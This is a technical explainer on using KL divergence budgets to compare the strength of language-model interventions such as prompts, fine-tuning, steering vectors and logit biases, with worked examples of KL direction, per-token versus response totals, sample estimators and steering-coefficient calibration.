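# Using KL divergence budgets to compare the strength of different model interventions

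## What a KL budget is and the argument for using it as a common unit

A KL budget is a limit on how far a change to a language model may move the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Developers have long used KL divergence to keep a model near its starting point during reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of responses. More recently, researchers have used it to compare methods of changing a model. They tune each method until all have moved the model by the same KL divergence, then see which has achieved the most.

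A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. After "To make soup, you'll need a", a model with only three tokens to choose from might give "pot" a probability of 0.7, "saucepan" 0.2 and "ladle" 0.1. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

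### Four interventions and their dials

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for changing what a model writes into four groups, according to whether they act on the model's input, weights, internal state or output.

- A prompt changes the text that the model reads. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, gives the example of an instruction, placed ahead of the user's question, to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.
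- Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on chosen examples. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the originals and trains a small add-on.
- A steering vector is a direction in the space of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes for each token. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations on texts without some trait from the average on texts with it, and then add it during generation, multiplied by a coefficient.
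- A decoding-time edit leaves prompt, weights and activations alone and changes how tokens or responses are selected from the model's probabilities. One example is a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's raw score before the draw; another is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that a reward model, a second model trained to grade responses, scores highest.

Each method has a setting that controls its strength, but these settings have no common scale across methods. Even within one method, they often can't be compared.

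Steering coefficients are hard to compare across papers. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, express most of their coefficients as a fraction of the activation vector's length and settle on values from 0.5 to 1.5, but go up to 15 for a method that steers individual attention heads. Miehling and colleagues use −10 to make a Llama 2 model less sycophantic. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, go up to 200. The coefficients are hard to compare partly because activations differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance of one coordinate of the internal state, among texts of the same class, is about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Adding 1 to such a coordinate therefore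 shifts it by ten standard deviations in the LLaMA model, but by less than a sixtieth of a standard deviation in the Gemma model.

Doubling the coefficient also does not double the effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model, and observed in real ones, that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient increases. At very large coefficients, the next-token distribution no longer depends on the prompt.

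Prompts have no numerical setting for strength. One can replace "always mention" with "often mention", but one cannot tell from the wording how much weaker the second instruction is. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that results also shift with phrasing and with the order of the examples in a prompt.

The obvious settings to adjust in fine-tuning are the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of steps. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports the same gap for a classifier of unsafe prompts, whose validation accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.00005 with LoRA and 0.000005 with full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at the same rate would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.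 *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a re-evaluation of ten LoRA methods, concludes that poorly chosen rates had made some newer variants look like improvements when plain LoRA often performed as well.

The effect of a logit bias depends on the token's starting probability, even though the arithmetic is simple. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference gives a range from −100 to 100 and explains that the software adds the bias to the token's score before sampling. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's odds by e, about 2.72, which raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.40 but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.0027. For this reason, OpenAI's help page warns that the effect varies with the model and the prompt. The n of best-of-n sampling has a similar weakness, since sixteen draws from a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will be nearly identical.

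### KL divergence and the nat

All of these settings describe what someone did to the model. KL divergence describes what happened to the probabilities. Write p(t) for the probability that the base model, the one without the intervention, gives to token t, and q(t) for the probability under the edited model, the one with it. Then

KL(edited‖base) = Σ q(t) · ln( q(t) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. For each token one takes the ratio of the new probability to the old, takes its natural logarithm, and weights the result by the new probability. Suppose that some intervention, say a prompt about small kitchens, changes the soup example from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1):

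| Token | Base | Edited | ln(edited/base) | Edited × ln(edited/base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.336 | −0.168 |
| saucepan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.277 |
| ladle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.109 |

The divergence is 0.109 nats. Nats are the unit of KL when it is computed with natural logarithms; base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Since e to the power 0.109 is about 1.12, a token drawn from the edited model is, on a geometric average, 1.12 times as probable under the edited model as under the base model. Single tokens can contribute negative amounts, as "pot" does here, but the total KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping the two models changes the value. KL(base‖edited), which averages under the base model's probabilities, is 0.097 nats for the same pair.

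That is the divergence at one position in one text. Averaging the divergence over many positions gives the KL for the whole intervention, in nats per token.

A logit bias of 1 on "saucepan" changes the base distribution to roughly (0.52, 0.40, 0.07). KL(edited‖base) is 0.109 nats, which happens to be the same as for the prompt. At this position, the one-sentence prompt and the bias are equally strong by this measure, though they produce slightly different distributions. The same bias on a token with a base probability of 0.001 gives a KL of only about 0.001 nats.

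Training settings can also hide differences in KL divergence. *SoFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method in which a single "gradient budget" controls how far the training targets depart from the base model's predictions. With the budget set to 0.5 on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the targets differed from the base model's predictions by 0.739 nats per token in science and 0.363 in mathematics. In both domains this was around 42 per cent of the largest change possible under the method, so the same setting produced nearly equal shares of the possible change but about twice as much KL divergence in science.

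### Budgets and matched comparisons

A KL budget specifies an amount of KL divergence between an edited model and its base model. It can be a ceiling, as in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which allows any fine-tuning that keeps KL(edited‖base) at or below a bound B. It can also be a target for a matched-KL comparison, which scales each intervention to the same measured KL and then compares the effects.

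Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, followed such a procedure because the same nominal coefficient changed outputs by different amounts in the eight methods they compared. All eight steer through sparse features, internal directions that a small auxiliary network extracts from the activations. For every combination of method, task, training seed and steering direction (towards the trait or away from it), they

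1. ran a range of coefficients, spaced logarithmically, over fixed text from the development data;
2. measured the KL per token at each coefficient;
3. interpolated to find the coefficient that would give 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 nats per token;
4. applied that coefficient to test data and measured the change in sentiment or truthfulness.

Before looking at any test scores, they chose the three budgets from the range that every method could reach. They based their main results on the 0.05 budget.

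*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tests whether a steering vector works because of the concept it represents or whether any push of the same size would have the same effect. It compares the vector with hundreds of random directions. A search adjusts the coefficient of each direction until its KL on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, without using scores on the behaviour itself.

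The usual control in such experiments gives the random vectors the same length as the real one, and Luo and colleagues explain why they matched KL instead. For a small push with coefficient c along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information, is a matrix that records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each internal direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. If one has 0.2 and another 0.002, a coefficient of 1 produces 0.1 nats with the first and 0.001 with the second, which needs a coefficient of 10 to catch up. Matching lengths leaves that difference in place; matching KL removes it. What remains free is how well each direction lines up with the behaviour, and that was the thing they wanted to test.

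### Three things "strength" can mean

When people call one intervention stronger than another, they may mean that it changes the outputs more, regardless of direction, that it produces more of the wanted behaviour, such as a larger share of answers that mention the bridge, or that it has more side effects on fluency, accuracy and answers to unrelated questions.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the wanted behaviour, which it calls preference, from the disturbance, which it treats as a loss of utility. In its example, a model is asked for a short restaurant review. Preference is the lean towards praise or complaint, and utility is whether the output is a readable review at all, so a coherent but scathing review has high utility even if the experimenter wanted praise. The paper found that stronger control raised preference and lowered utility across weight changes,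 LoRA and steering vectors.

Interventions can rank differently on different measures. On Qwen3-8B, Cai and colleagues found that a steering method slightly beat prompting at deciding whether to call a tool, ask for more information or decline (42.0 against 40.5 per cent), but did much worse on success in the follow-up turn (16.25 against 24.5 per cent). Miehling and colleagues tested a method that makes a model attend more to its instructions, and found that raising its strength past about 10 to 15 reduced both response quality and the instruction following that the method was supposed to improve.

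By definition, KL measures how much a model's outputs change. Researchers also use it as a proxy for unwanted disturbance by measuring it on text where the outputs should not change. Sadeghi and Becker call the average KL on neutral sentences the "side effect" and hold it fixed so that no direction "gains only by perturbing the model more". Kaneko and colleagues measure KL on text from the task itself and describe it only as the magnitude of the change in output. Much of the disagreement over what equal KL establishes depends on whether people take KL to mean output change or unwanted disturbance.

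### The argument in five premises

Researchers seldom write out the full argument for using KL as a common unit. Judging by how they use it, the argument is that interventions with the same average KL per token from the base model are equally strong, so the one that produces more of the wanted behaviour at that KL is more efficient. This argument depends on five premises.

1. Every intervention ends in a next-token distribution, so the same number can be computed for all of them. Cai and colleagues make this point when they observe that steering, prompting and fine-tuning operate in different spaces but can still be compared by the output distributions they produce. The alternative is to find a common form inside the model. Xu and colleagues do so by writing weight changes and steering vectors as updates to a single layer's equation, a scheme that does not take in prompts or decoding rules.

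2. The number does not depend on the text it is measured on. Sadeghi and Becker use neutral sentences from Wikipedia, Luo and colleagues a bank of unrelated prompts followed over 16 tokens, and Kaneko and colleagues sentences and questions from the tasks they steer. Anyone who sets 0.05 nats from one study beside 0.05 from another relies on this premise.

3. Equal numbers mean equal effect, or at least equal damage. The weaker version is the one that a matched-KL comparison needs, since if equal KL guaranteed equal amounts of the wanted behaviour there would be nothing left to compare. Even so, Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on a particular task.

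4. The average stands for the whole distribution of KL over tokens and prompts. An average of 0.05 nats over a hundred tokens can come from 0.05 at every token, or from 5 nats at one token and none at the other ninety-nine. The premise treats these as the same.

5. The base model is the right zero point. Cai and colleagues take as their reference the base model together with its fixed decoding procedure, such as its sampling temperature. Kaneko and colleagues start elsewhere, because their methods replace the model's activations with approximate reconstructions, and this alters the output before any steering begins. They measure from the reconstructed model with the coefficient at zero. In GPT-2 Large the reconstruction alone had already moved the outputs by 0.083 to 0.137 nats, depending on the method, which is more than the 0.05 they then allowed for steering.

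## Which KL: direction, length and estimation

"The KL from the base model" can mean several numbers for the same pair of models. The value depends on which model's probabilities weight the average and on whether the total is divided by response length. Nobody can compute it exactly for whole responses, so the reported value also depends on the estimation method.

### The two directions

KL(edited‖base) and KL(base‖edited) came to 0.109 and 0.097 nats in the soup example, a small gap because the edit was mild. The gap becomes large when an intervention introduces a word or removes one. Suppose that one intervention raises a single token's probability from 0.001 to 0.2, another cuts a token from 0.2 to 0.001, and in both cases the other tokens keep their proportions:

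| Change to the token | KL(edited‖base) | KL(base‖edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.882 | 0.217 |
| Cut from 0.2 to 0.001 | 0.217 | 0.882 |

KL(edited‖base) weights each log-ratio by the edited model's probability, so it penalizes the edited model for often writing text that was unlikely under the base model. KL(base‖edited) weights by the base model's probability and penalizes the edited model for giving low probability to text that was likely under the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the two penalties similarly and uses KL(edited‖base) for most of the training it covers.

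The choice of direction can therefore reverse a ranking. A prompt that makes a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge resembles the top row of the table, and a logit bias against a word resembles the bottom row. The prompt is about four times as strong as the bias under KL(edited‖base), but only about a quarter as strong under KL(base‖edited). If the bias reduced the word's probability to zero, KL(edited‖base) would rise only to 0.223 nats, while KL(base‖edited) would become infinite.

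The choice of direction matters less for small edits. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training libraries follow, notes that a family of divergences, including KL in both directions, behaves like the same quadratic function when two distributions are close. Moving 0.02 of probability from "pot" to "saucepan", instead of 0.2, shrinks the gap between the two directions from 12 per cent to 2 per cent.

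Papers use "reverse KL" for both directions, so the name alone doesn't identify which one is meant. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, uses it for KL(edited‖base), while Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use it for KL(base‖edited).

### From tokens to whole responses

So far the divergence has been between two next-token distributions. KL divergence can also compare the two models' distributions over whole responses, treating each response as a single outcome. The chain rule of probability connects the two quantities.

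A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Write y for a response, yₜ for its token at position t (counting the marker that ends the response) and y₍<t₎ for everything before that position. With q for the edited model and p for the base model,

ln( q(y) / p(y) ) = Σₜ ln( q(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / p(yₜ | y₍<t₎) )

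The KL between whole responses is the average of the left-hand side over responses that the edited model writes. To average the right-hand side, hold the prefix y₍<t₎ fixed and average over the next token, which gives the ordinary next-token KL at that position. Then average over prefixes, which also come from the edited model:

response KL(edited‖base) = average over y from q of Σₜ KL( q(· | y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | y₍<t₎) )

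Tang and Munos state the rule in this form. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give it as a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the probability of reaching it.

A small case shows the rule at work. The probabilities come from Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, with words put in for their letters. Two models write two-word menu entries:

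| Entry | Base | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| hot soup | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| cold soup | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| cold tea | 1/2 | 0 |

Every response the edited model writes is twice as probable under it as under the base model, so the response KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The per-token KLs give the same total. For the first word, the edited model is split evenly between "hot" and "cold" while the base model gives them 1/4 and 3/4, so the KL is 0.144. After "hot", both models always write "soup", so the KL is zero. After "cold", the edited model always writes "soup" and the base model does so a third of the time, so the KL is ln 3, or 1.099. The edited model writes "cold" half the time, so the expected total is 0.144 + ½ × 1.099 = 0.693.

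The weights must come from the model named first. The base model writes "cold" three quarters of the time, and weighting by that frequency gives 0.968 nats, which is not the KL between the models' responses in either direction. Likewise, measuring KL(edited‖base) along text that the edited model did not write gives a valid average of next-token divergences, but not a divergence between responses.

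### Response totals and per-token averages

The chain rule gives the total KL over a response, which most matched-KL comparisons divide by the number of tokens. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 20-token response and 20 nats over a 200-token one. On a geometric average, the short response is about 7 times as probable under the edited model as under the base model, and the long one about 485 million times. Two interventions with the same per-token average can therefore differ greatly in how easy it is to tell, from a complete response, which model wrote it.

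Dividing by length also makes interventions that lengthen answers look weaker. Suppose a steering vector adds 0.2 nats at each of the first 20 tokens, which set the answer's tone, and 0.02 nats at every token after that. If the answer stops at 20 tokens, the total is 4 nats and the average is 0.2 nats per token. If the vector also lengthens the answer to 200 tokens, the total nearly doubles to 7.6 nats, but the average falls by about four fifths, to 0.038. An instruction to answer in one word, by contrast, looks stronger by average because its divergence is concentrated in very few tokens.

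With several responses, "mean KL per token" can also refer to two different averages. Suppose a 20-token response has a total KL of 4 nats and a 180-token response has a total of 3.6. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.038 nats per token, while averaging within each response first and then across the two gives 0.11.

Some published KL figures are totals per response, and others are averages per token. The sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds up the log-ratios over a response, so the curve it plots during training is a total. Amini and colleagues report a total of 6.76 nats for a model trained to write positive film reviews. Re and colleagues repeated that experiment with continuations of at most 50 tokens and got a total of 6.69 nats, or at least 0.13 per token. That total is more than a hundred times the 0.05 nats per token that Kaneko and colleagues allowed for steering, but the per-token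 figure could be less than three times as large.

Average KL per token suits interventions that act on each prediction, such as a steering vector, while total KL suits best-of-n sampling, which chooses among complete responses. Comparing the two kinds of intervention also requires the response lengths.

### Estimating from samples

Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL at a single token position. There are infinitely many possible responses, so the KL over whole responses has to be estimated by sampling responses from the edited model and averaging a quantity computed on each one.

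The simplest thing to average is the log-ratio of each token that the model actually drew. It needs only two numbers per token. The full distributions for a 1,000-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take 150 million numbers per model. The log-ratio is also unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws is the true KL, but it is noisy. Schulman calls it k1 and sets it beside two alternatives. With r for the base model's probability of the drawn token divided by the edited model's, they are

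k1 = −ln r  k2 = ½ (ln r)²  k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

In the soup example they take these values:

| Token drawn | Chance of drawing it | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 0.5 | −0.336 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| saucepan | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| ladle | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.109 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.487 | 0.096 | 0.071 |

Half of the draws give a negative k1, although a KL divergence can never be negative. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 2,000 draws with k1 and about 43 with k3. The estimator k2 also has low variance, but it is biased and here converges to a value 14 per cent too high.

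Schulman obtained k3 by adding r − 1 to −ln r. Provided that the edited model can produce everything the base model can, r averages 1 under the edited model, so the added term averages zero. The two terms partly cancel, because r − 1 is high when −ln r is low. k3 is never negative, because ln r is never greater than r − 1. In Schulman's test on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k3 had little advantage, with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the true KL compared with 2 times for k1.

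For larger edits, k3 can be much worse than k1. In the earlier example, an intervention cut a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.001. The edited model draws that token once in a thousand times, and k3 is then about 194. On all other draws it is 0.023. The true KL is 0.217, and about 90% of it comes from the rare draw. A sample of 100 draws will miss that token nine times out of ten and give an estimate about a tenth of the true value. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.17 for k1 and 6.1 for k3.

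Amini and colleagues found this problem in a real model. They took a GPT-2 model that had learned to write film reviews and trained it further on pairs of better and worse responses to make its reviews more positive. They then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts and compared several KL estimators, including a new one of their own.

Their estimator uses Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever one can compute it. The edited model still generates the response, but the estimator replaces the drawn token's log-ratio at each position with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, so only the prefixes remain random. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it adds little computing time because the models have already produced the probabilities.

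The results below are for estimates from a single sample per prompt, in nats, with those of Re and colleagues' replication alongside:

| Estimator | Amini: mean | Amini: standard deviation | Re: mean | Re: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (k1) | 6.76 | 0.16 | 6.69 | 3.32 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.47 | 35.67 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 6.69 | 2.05 |

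The standard deviations in the two experiments differ by a factor of roughly 20. This is close to the square root of 512, as expected if Amini and colleagues averaged over the prompts before measuring the spread. The ranking is the same in both experiments. Amini and colleagues attribute the wide spread of k3 to occasional negative reviews, which were still probable under the base model but very rare under the edited one.

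This test is harder on k3 than most uses are, because Amini and colleagues applied the formula to whole responses, where r is the product of the ratios at every token and can become very large. Training libraries usually compute k3 for each token and add up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. The ratios then no longer multiply, though a single token's ratio can still be large, as the example of the suppressed word shows.

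Amini and colleagues also offered a proof that their Rao-Blackwellized estimator never has a higher variance than the plain log-ratio. Re and colleagues disproved the claim with the menu example. In that example, the log-ratio is exactly ln 2 for both possible responses, so it has no variance. This is because a low value on "cold" and a high value on the "soup" after it cancel. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator replaces both values with exact averages, which no longer cancel, and gives 0.144 for "hot soup" and 1.242 for "cold soup".

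Such cases seem to be uncommon. On 4,096 prompts across several pairs of models, the log-ratio had the lower variance on 1.5 per cent of prompts. Rao-Blackwellization helped most when the models were close together. It cut the variance by 89 to 94 per cent between successive training rounds of a Gemma-2 model, but by only 14 per cent for the film-review model, with continuations of up to 256 tokens. The method should therefore help most in matched-KL comparisons, which tend to use small budgets.

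On a fixed text that neither model wrote, KL has to be computed with the exact sum at each position, which does not depend on which token comes next in the text. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the model named first, and on other tokens it does not estimate the KL in either direction.

Even the exact sum can fail when the two distributions are nearly equal, because it adds positive and negative terms that almost cancel. If the soup edit moves only 0.02 of probability, the terms are −0.0197 and 0.0210 and their sum is 0.0013, so a small rounding error in either term becomes a large error in the KL. Amos shows that the log-ratios themselves can also round to zero, and warns that low-precision number formats make the problem worse. Computing k3 for every token in the vocabulary and taking the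 weighted sum avoids the cancellation, because the total is the same but no term is negative.

### Keeping only the top tokens

To save memory, many programs keep only the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. Dropping the rest leaves a sum that is no longer a KL and can be negative. In the soup example, keeping only "pot" gives −0.168 nats. Merging the dropped tokens into one category called "other" gives 0.087 nats. This is a true KL between coarser distributions and never exceeds the full KL, but it misses any change within "other", here the shift between "saucepan" and "ladle". *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that such merging changes what a training run optimises, unless "other" contains only one token.

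In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) remove the bias by drawing one token from the tail and adding its log-ratio, weighted by the tail's total probability. In the soup example, the tail has probability 0.5. The drawn token is "saucepan" with probability 0.8, which adds 0.347, and "ladle" with probability 0.2, which adds nothing. The average addition is 0.277, which raises the average estimate from −0.168 to the true value of 0.109. The extra draw adds noise, so in their simulations plain truncation had the smaller error until the sample was large. They suggest adding the tail token when k is small and considering plain truncation when k is large.

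It also matters which model supplies the top-k list. If an intervention raises the probability of "Golden" from almost zero to 0.2, most of its KL(edited‖base) comes from that token, which may not be in the base model's top k. Zhang and Ba avoid this problem by taking the list from the model whose probabilities weight the sum.

### Training against an estimate

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still fail as a training penalty, because training follows the gradient, the direction of small weight changes that would lower the penalty. Tang and Munos derived the gradient that results from differentiating each estimate directly. With k1, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. With k3, the gradient at each token is that of KL(base‖edited), even though its value estimates KL(edited‖base). With k2, the gradient at each token is correct,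 even though its value is a biased estimate of KL.

All three omit part of the gradient for whole responses, because an early token also changes which prefixes come later. Zhang and Ba argue that omitting this part does no harm in long reasoning tasks, because the full gradient penalises each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it.

Shah and colleagues tested the consequences by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Differentiating k1 made some runs unstable. Subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse. Subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient for whole responses, was stable and produced better models. The evidence for Rao-Blackwellization in training is mixed. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, 76 per cent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL came from runs that used it. Shenfeld,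 Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried it for a different kind of fine-tuning and saw no measurable gain over the exact next-token KL with the simpler, incomplete gradient.

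## Computing the budget for steering, prompts, fine-tuning and decoding edits

To compare interventions by KL divergence, we need the next-token probabilities with and without each intervention at the same positions. To use KL as a budget, we also need a setting that we can adjust until the KL reaches a chosen value. Steering vectors meet both requirements. Prompts have no such setting, and best-of-n sampling doesn't compute the altered next-token probabilities.

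### Steering vectors

To measure the KL of a steering vector, one runs the model over the same text twice, with the vector and without it, and averages the exact next-token KL over positions. Finding the coefficient that gives a particular KL takes more work, but small changes allow a shortcut because KL grows with the square of the coefficient.

This follows from the way a model turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities: it exponentiates them and divides by the total. Suppose that an intervention adds δᵢ to the logit of token i. The new probability is qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(δᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ · exp(δⱼ). The log-ratio of new to old probability is therefore δᵢ − ln Z, and

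KL(edited‖base) = Σ qᵢδᵢ − ln Z

This is exact. Now let the shifts be small, with mean μ and variance σ² under the base model's probabilities. Then ln Z is approximately μ + ½σ². The average shift under the edited model's probabilities is approximately μ + σ², which is higher than μ because the edit moves probability towards the tokens with the larger shifts. Subtracting one from the other gives

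KL ≈ ½σ²

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the KL divergence as about half the variance of the shift in the logits. The mean of the shift doesn't matter, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities. At this level of approximation, the KL divergence is the same in both directions.

A steering vector v shifts the logits through the layers above it. For a small coefficient c, the shift is about c · Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. The variance of that shift is c² · vᵀFv, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J is the Fisher information. Half this variance approximates the KL divergence, which gives Luo and colleagues' formula, ½c²vᵀFv. Computing the logit shift and taking its variance directly avoids building F, which has a row and a column for every activation.

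Entesari and colleagues add their vectors just before the output layer, where J is that layer's weight matrix. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same quadratic form for vectors added at an intermediate layer. It also computes a second KL over only the tokens unrelated to the concept, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, so that the intended change does not count as a side effect.

If a coefficient of 4 gives 0.05 nats, the square law predicts that reaching 0.1 nats takes a coefficient of 4 × √2, or about 5.7, and reaching 0.2 nats takes 8. The behaviour score should rise in proportion to the coefficient, and therefore to the square root of the KL, so quadrupling the budget should double the effect. Luo and colleagues found that the square law for KL held in 12 fits, but the behavioural effect per square root of KL changed with the size of the push. They warn against extrapolating results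 from one budget to another.

A logit bias on "saucepan" in the soup example shows where the approximation breaks down. The base probability is 0.2, so a bias of b produces a variance of 0.16b²:

| Bias | Half the variance | KL(edited‖base) | KL(base‖edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00080 | 0.00083 | 0.00082 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 2.000 | 1.452 | 2.417 |
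| 10 | 8.000 | 1.607 | 6.391 |

At a bias of 1, the square-law approximation is 27 per cent too low for KL(edited‖base), and at 5 it is too high. Entesari and colleagues note that neither quantity is a general upper limit on the other. KL(edited‖base) levels off at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, as the edited model approaches always writing "saucepan". KL(base‖edited) keeps rising by about 0.8 nats for each unit of bias. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports similar linear growth in KL(base‖edited) for steering multipliers of 5, 10 and 20, far outside the range where the square law holds. It treats a KL of 12 or more as a sign that an intervention has disrupted the output too much to work. All seven of its successful interventions fell below that limit, but twelve of its failed interventions did too.

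### Finding the coefficient

Because the square law is only approximate, researchers usually search for the coefficient. A bracketed search starts with one coefficient that gives too little KL and another that gives too much, tries a value between them, and keeps the half that contains the target. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes such a search, but for a fixed coherence score instead of a fixed KL. The search starts with a range from 0 to 10, halves it until it is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten steps, and then interpolates between the two settings closest to the target.

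Luo and colleagues accept any KL from 0.09 to 0.11 nats, which is within 10 per cent of the target. Since KL scales with the square of the coefficient, the coefficient can vary by only about 5 per cent either way. Most of the computation comes from repeating the search for every direction. In one of their studies, each combination of model and behaviour involved 2,999 separately calibrated interventions.

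Halving works only if KL rises with the coefficient. At any given position, it always does for a vector added just before the output layer. It may not for a vector added earlier, because the layers in between can transform its effect nonlinearly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that the next-token distribution approaches a limit as the coefficient becomes very large. KL then levels off too, so a budget above that level may be out of reach for that vector.

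Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, replace the search with a formula. They steer reasoning models towards shorter working and want KL(base‖edited) to stay below 0.001 nats. Their derivation has three steps:

1. KL(base‖edited) is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the logit shift.
2. The length of the shift is at most ac + ½Lc², where a is the shift per unit of coefficient and L limits how fast that response changes as the activation moves.
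3. Squaring the second expression and dividing by four gives KL ≤ ¼a²c² + ¼aLc³ + (1/16)L²c⁴.

They drop the last term, solve the resulting cubic equation for c, and reduce the answer by a safety factor to compensate for the dropped term. If the logits change linearly with c, L is zero and the largest permitted coefficient for a budget of ε is 2√ε/a. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.063/a.

The bound can be very loose. A bias of 1 on "saucepan" has a squared length of 1, which gives a bound of 0.25 nats, while the true KL is 0.095. Squared length counts every token equally, however improbable. Adding 1 to all the logits of a 150,000-token vocabulary gives a squared length of 150,000 but a KL of zero. A coefficient chosen with this formula may therefore use only a small part of the budget.

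In practice, the formula provides a quick calibration rather than a guarantee. Azizi and colleagues estimate a and L from 50 sample activations, taking the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. At about half of those activations, the logits respond more strongly than the formula assumes. The calibration takes a few seconds even for large models. When they tried a range of coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula's coefficient was close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

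### Setting the strength at each token

A fixed coefficient produces a different KL at every position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the coefficient at which a token's probability peaks also varies with the context, and they suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. Several methods choose a separate strength for each token.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, base that choice on KL. At each token they compute the probabilities without steering and with a strength of 2, keep the most likely tokens from both, and measure KL(base‖edited) between the two shortened distributions. They use the result, capped at 2, as the steering strength, aiming to stop steering once it is no longer needed. For example, a model that has begun its answer in Italian will probably continue in Italian, so steering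 towards Italian changes little and the strength falls. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the strength generally dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

This rule uses KL but does not impose a KL budget. It steers hardest where steering changes the distribution most. If a strength of 2 would produce a KL of k at some token, the rule applies a strength of k there, which by the square law produces about k³/4 nats. A token with k = 0.5 gets 0.03 nats and a token with k = 2 gets 2 nats, so a fourfold difference in sensitivity becomes a 64-fold difference in KL. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes the rule alongside schedules that ignore KL, such as steering only the first few tokens or letting the strength decay over the response. One could scale any of these schedules as a whole to meet an average KL budget.

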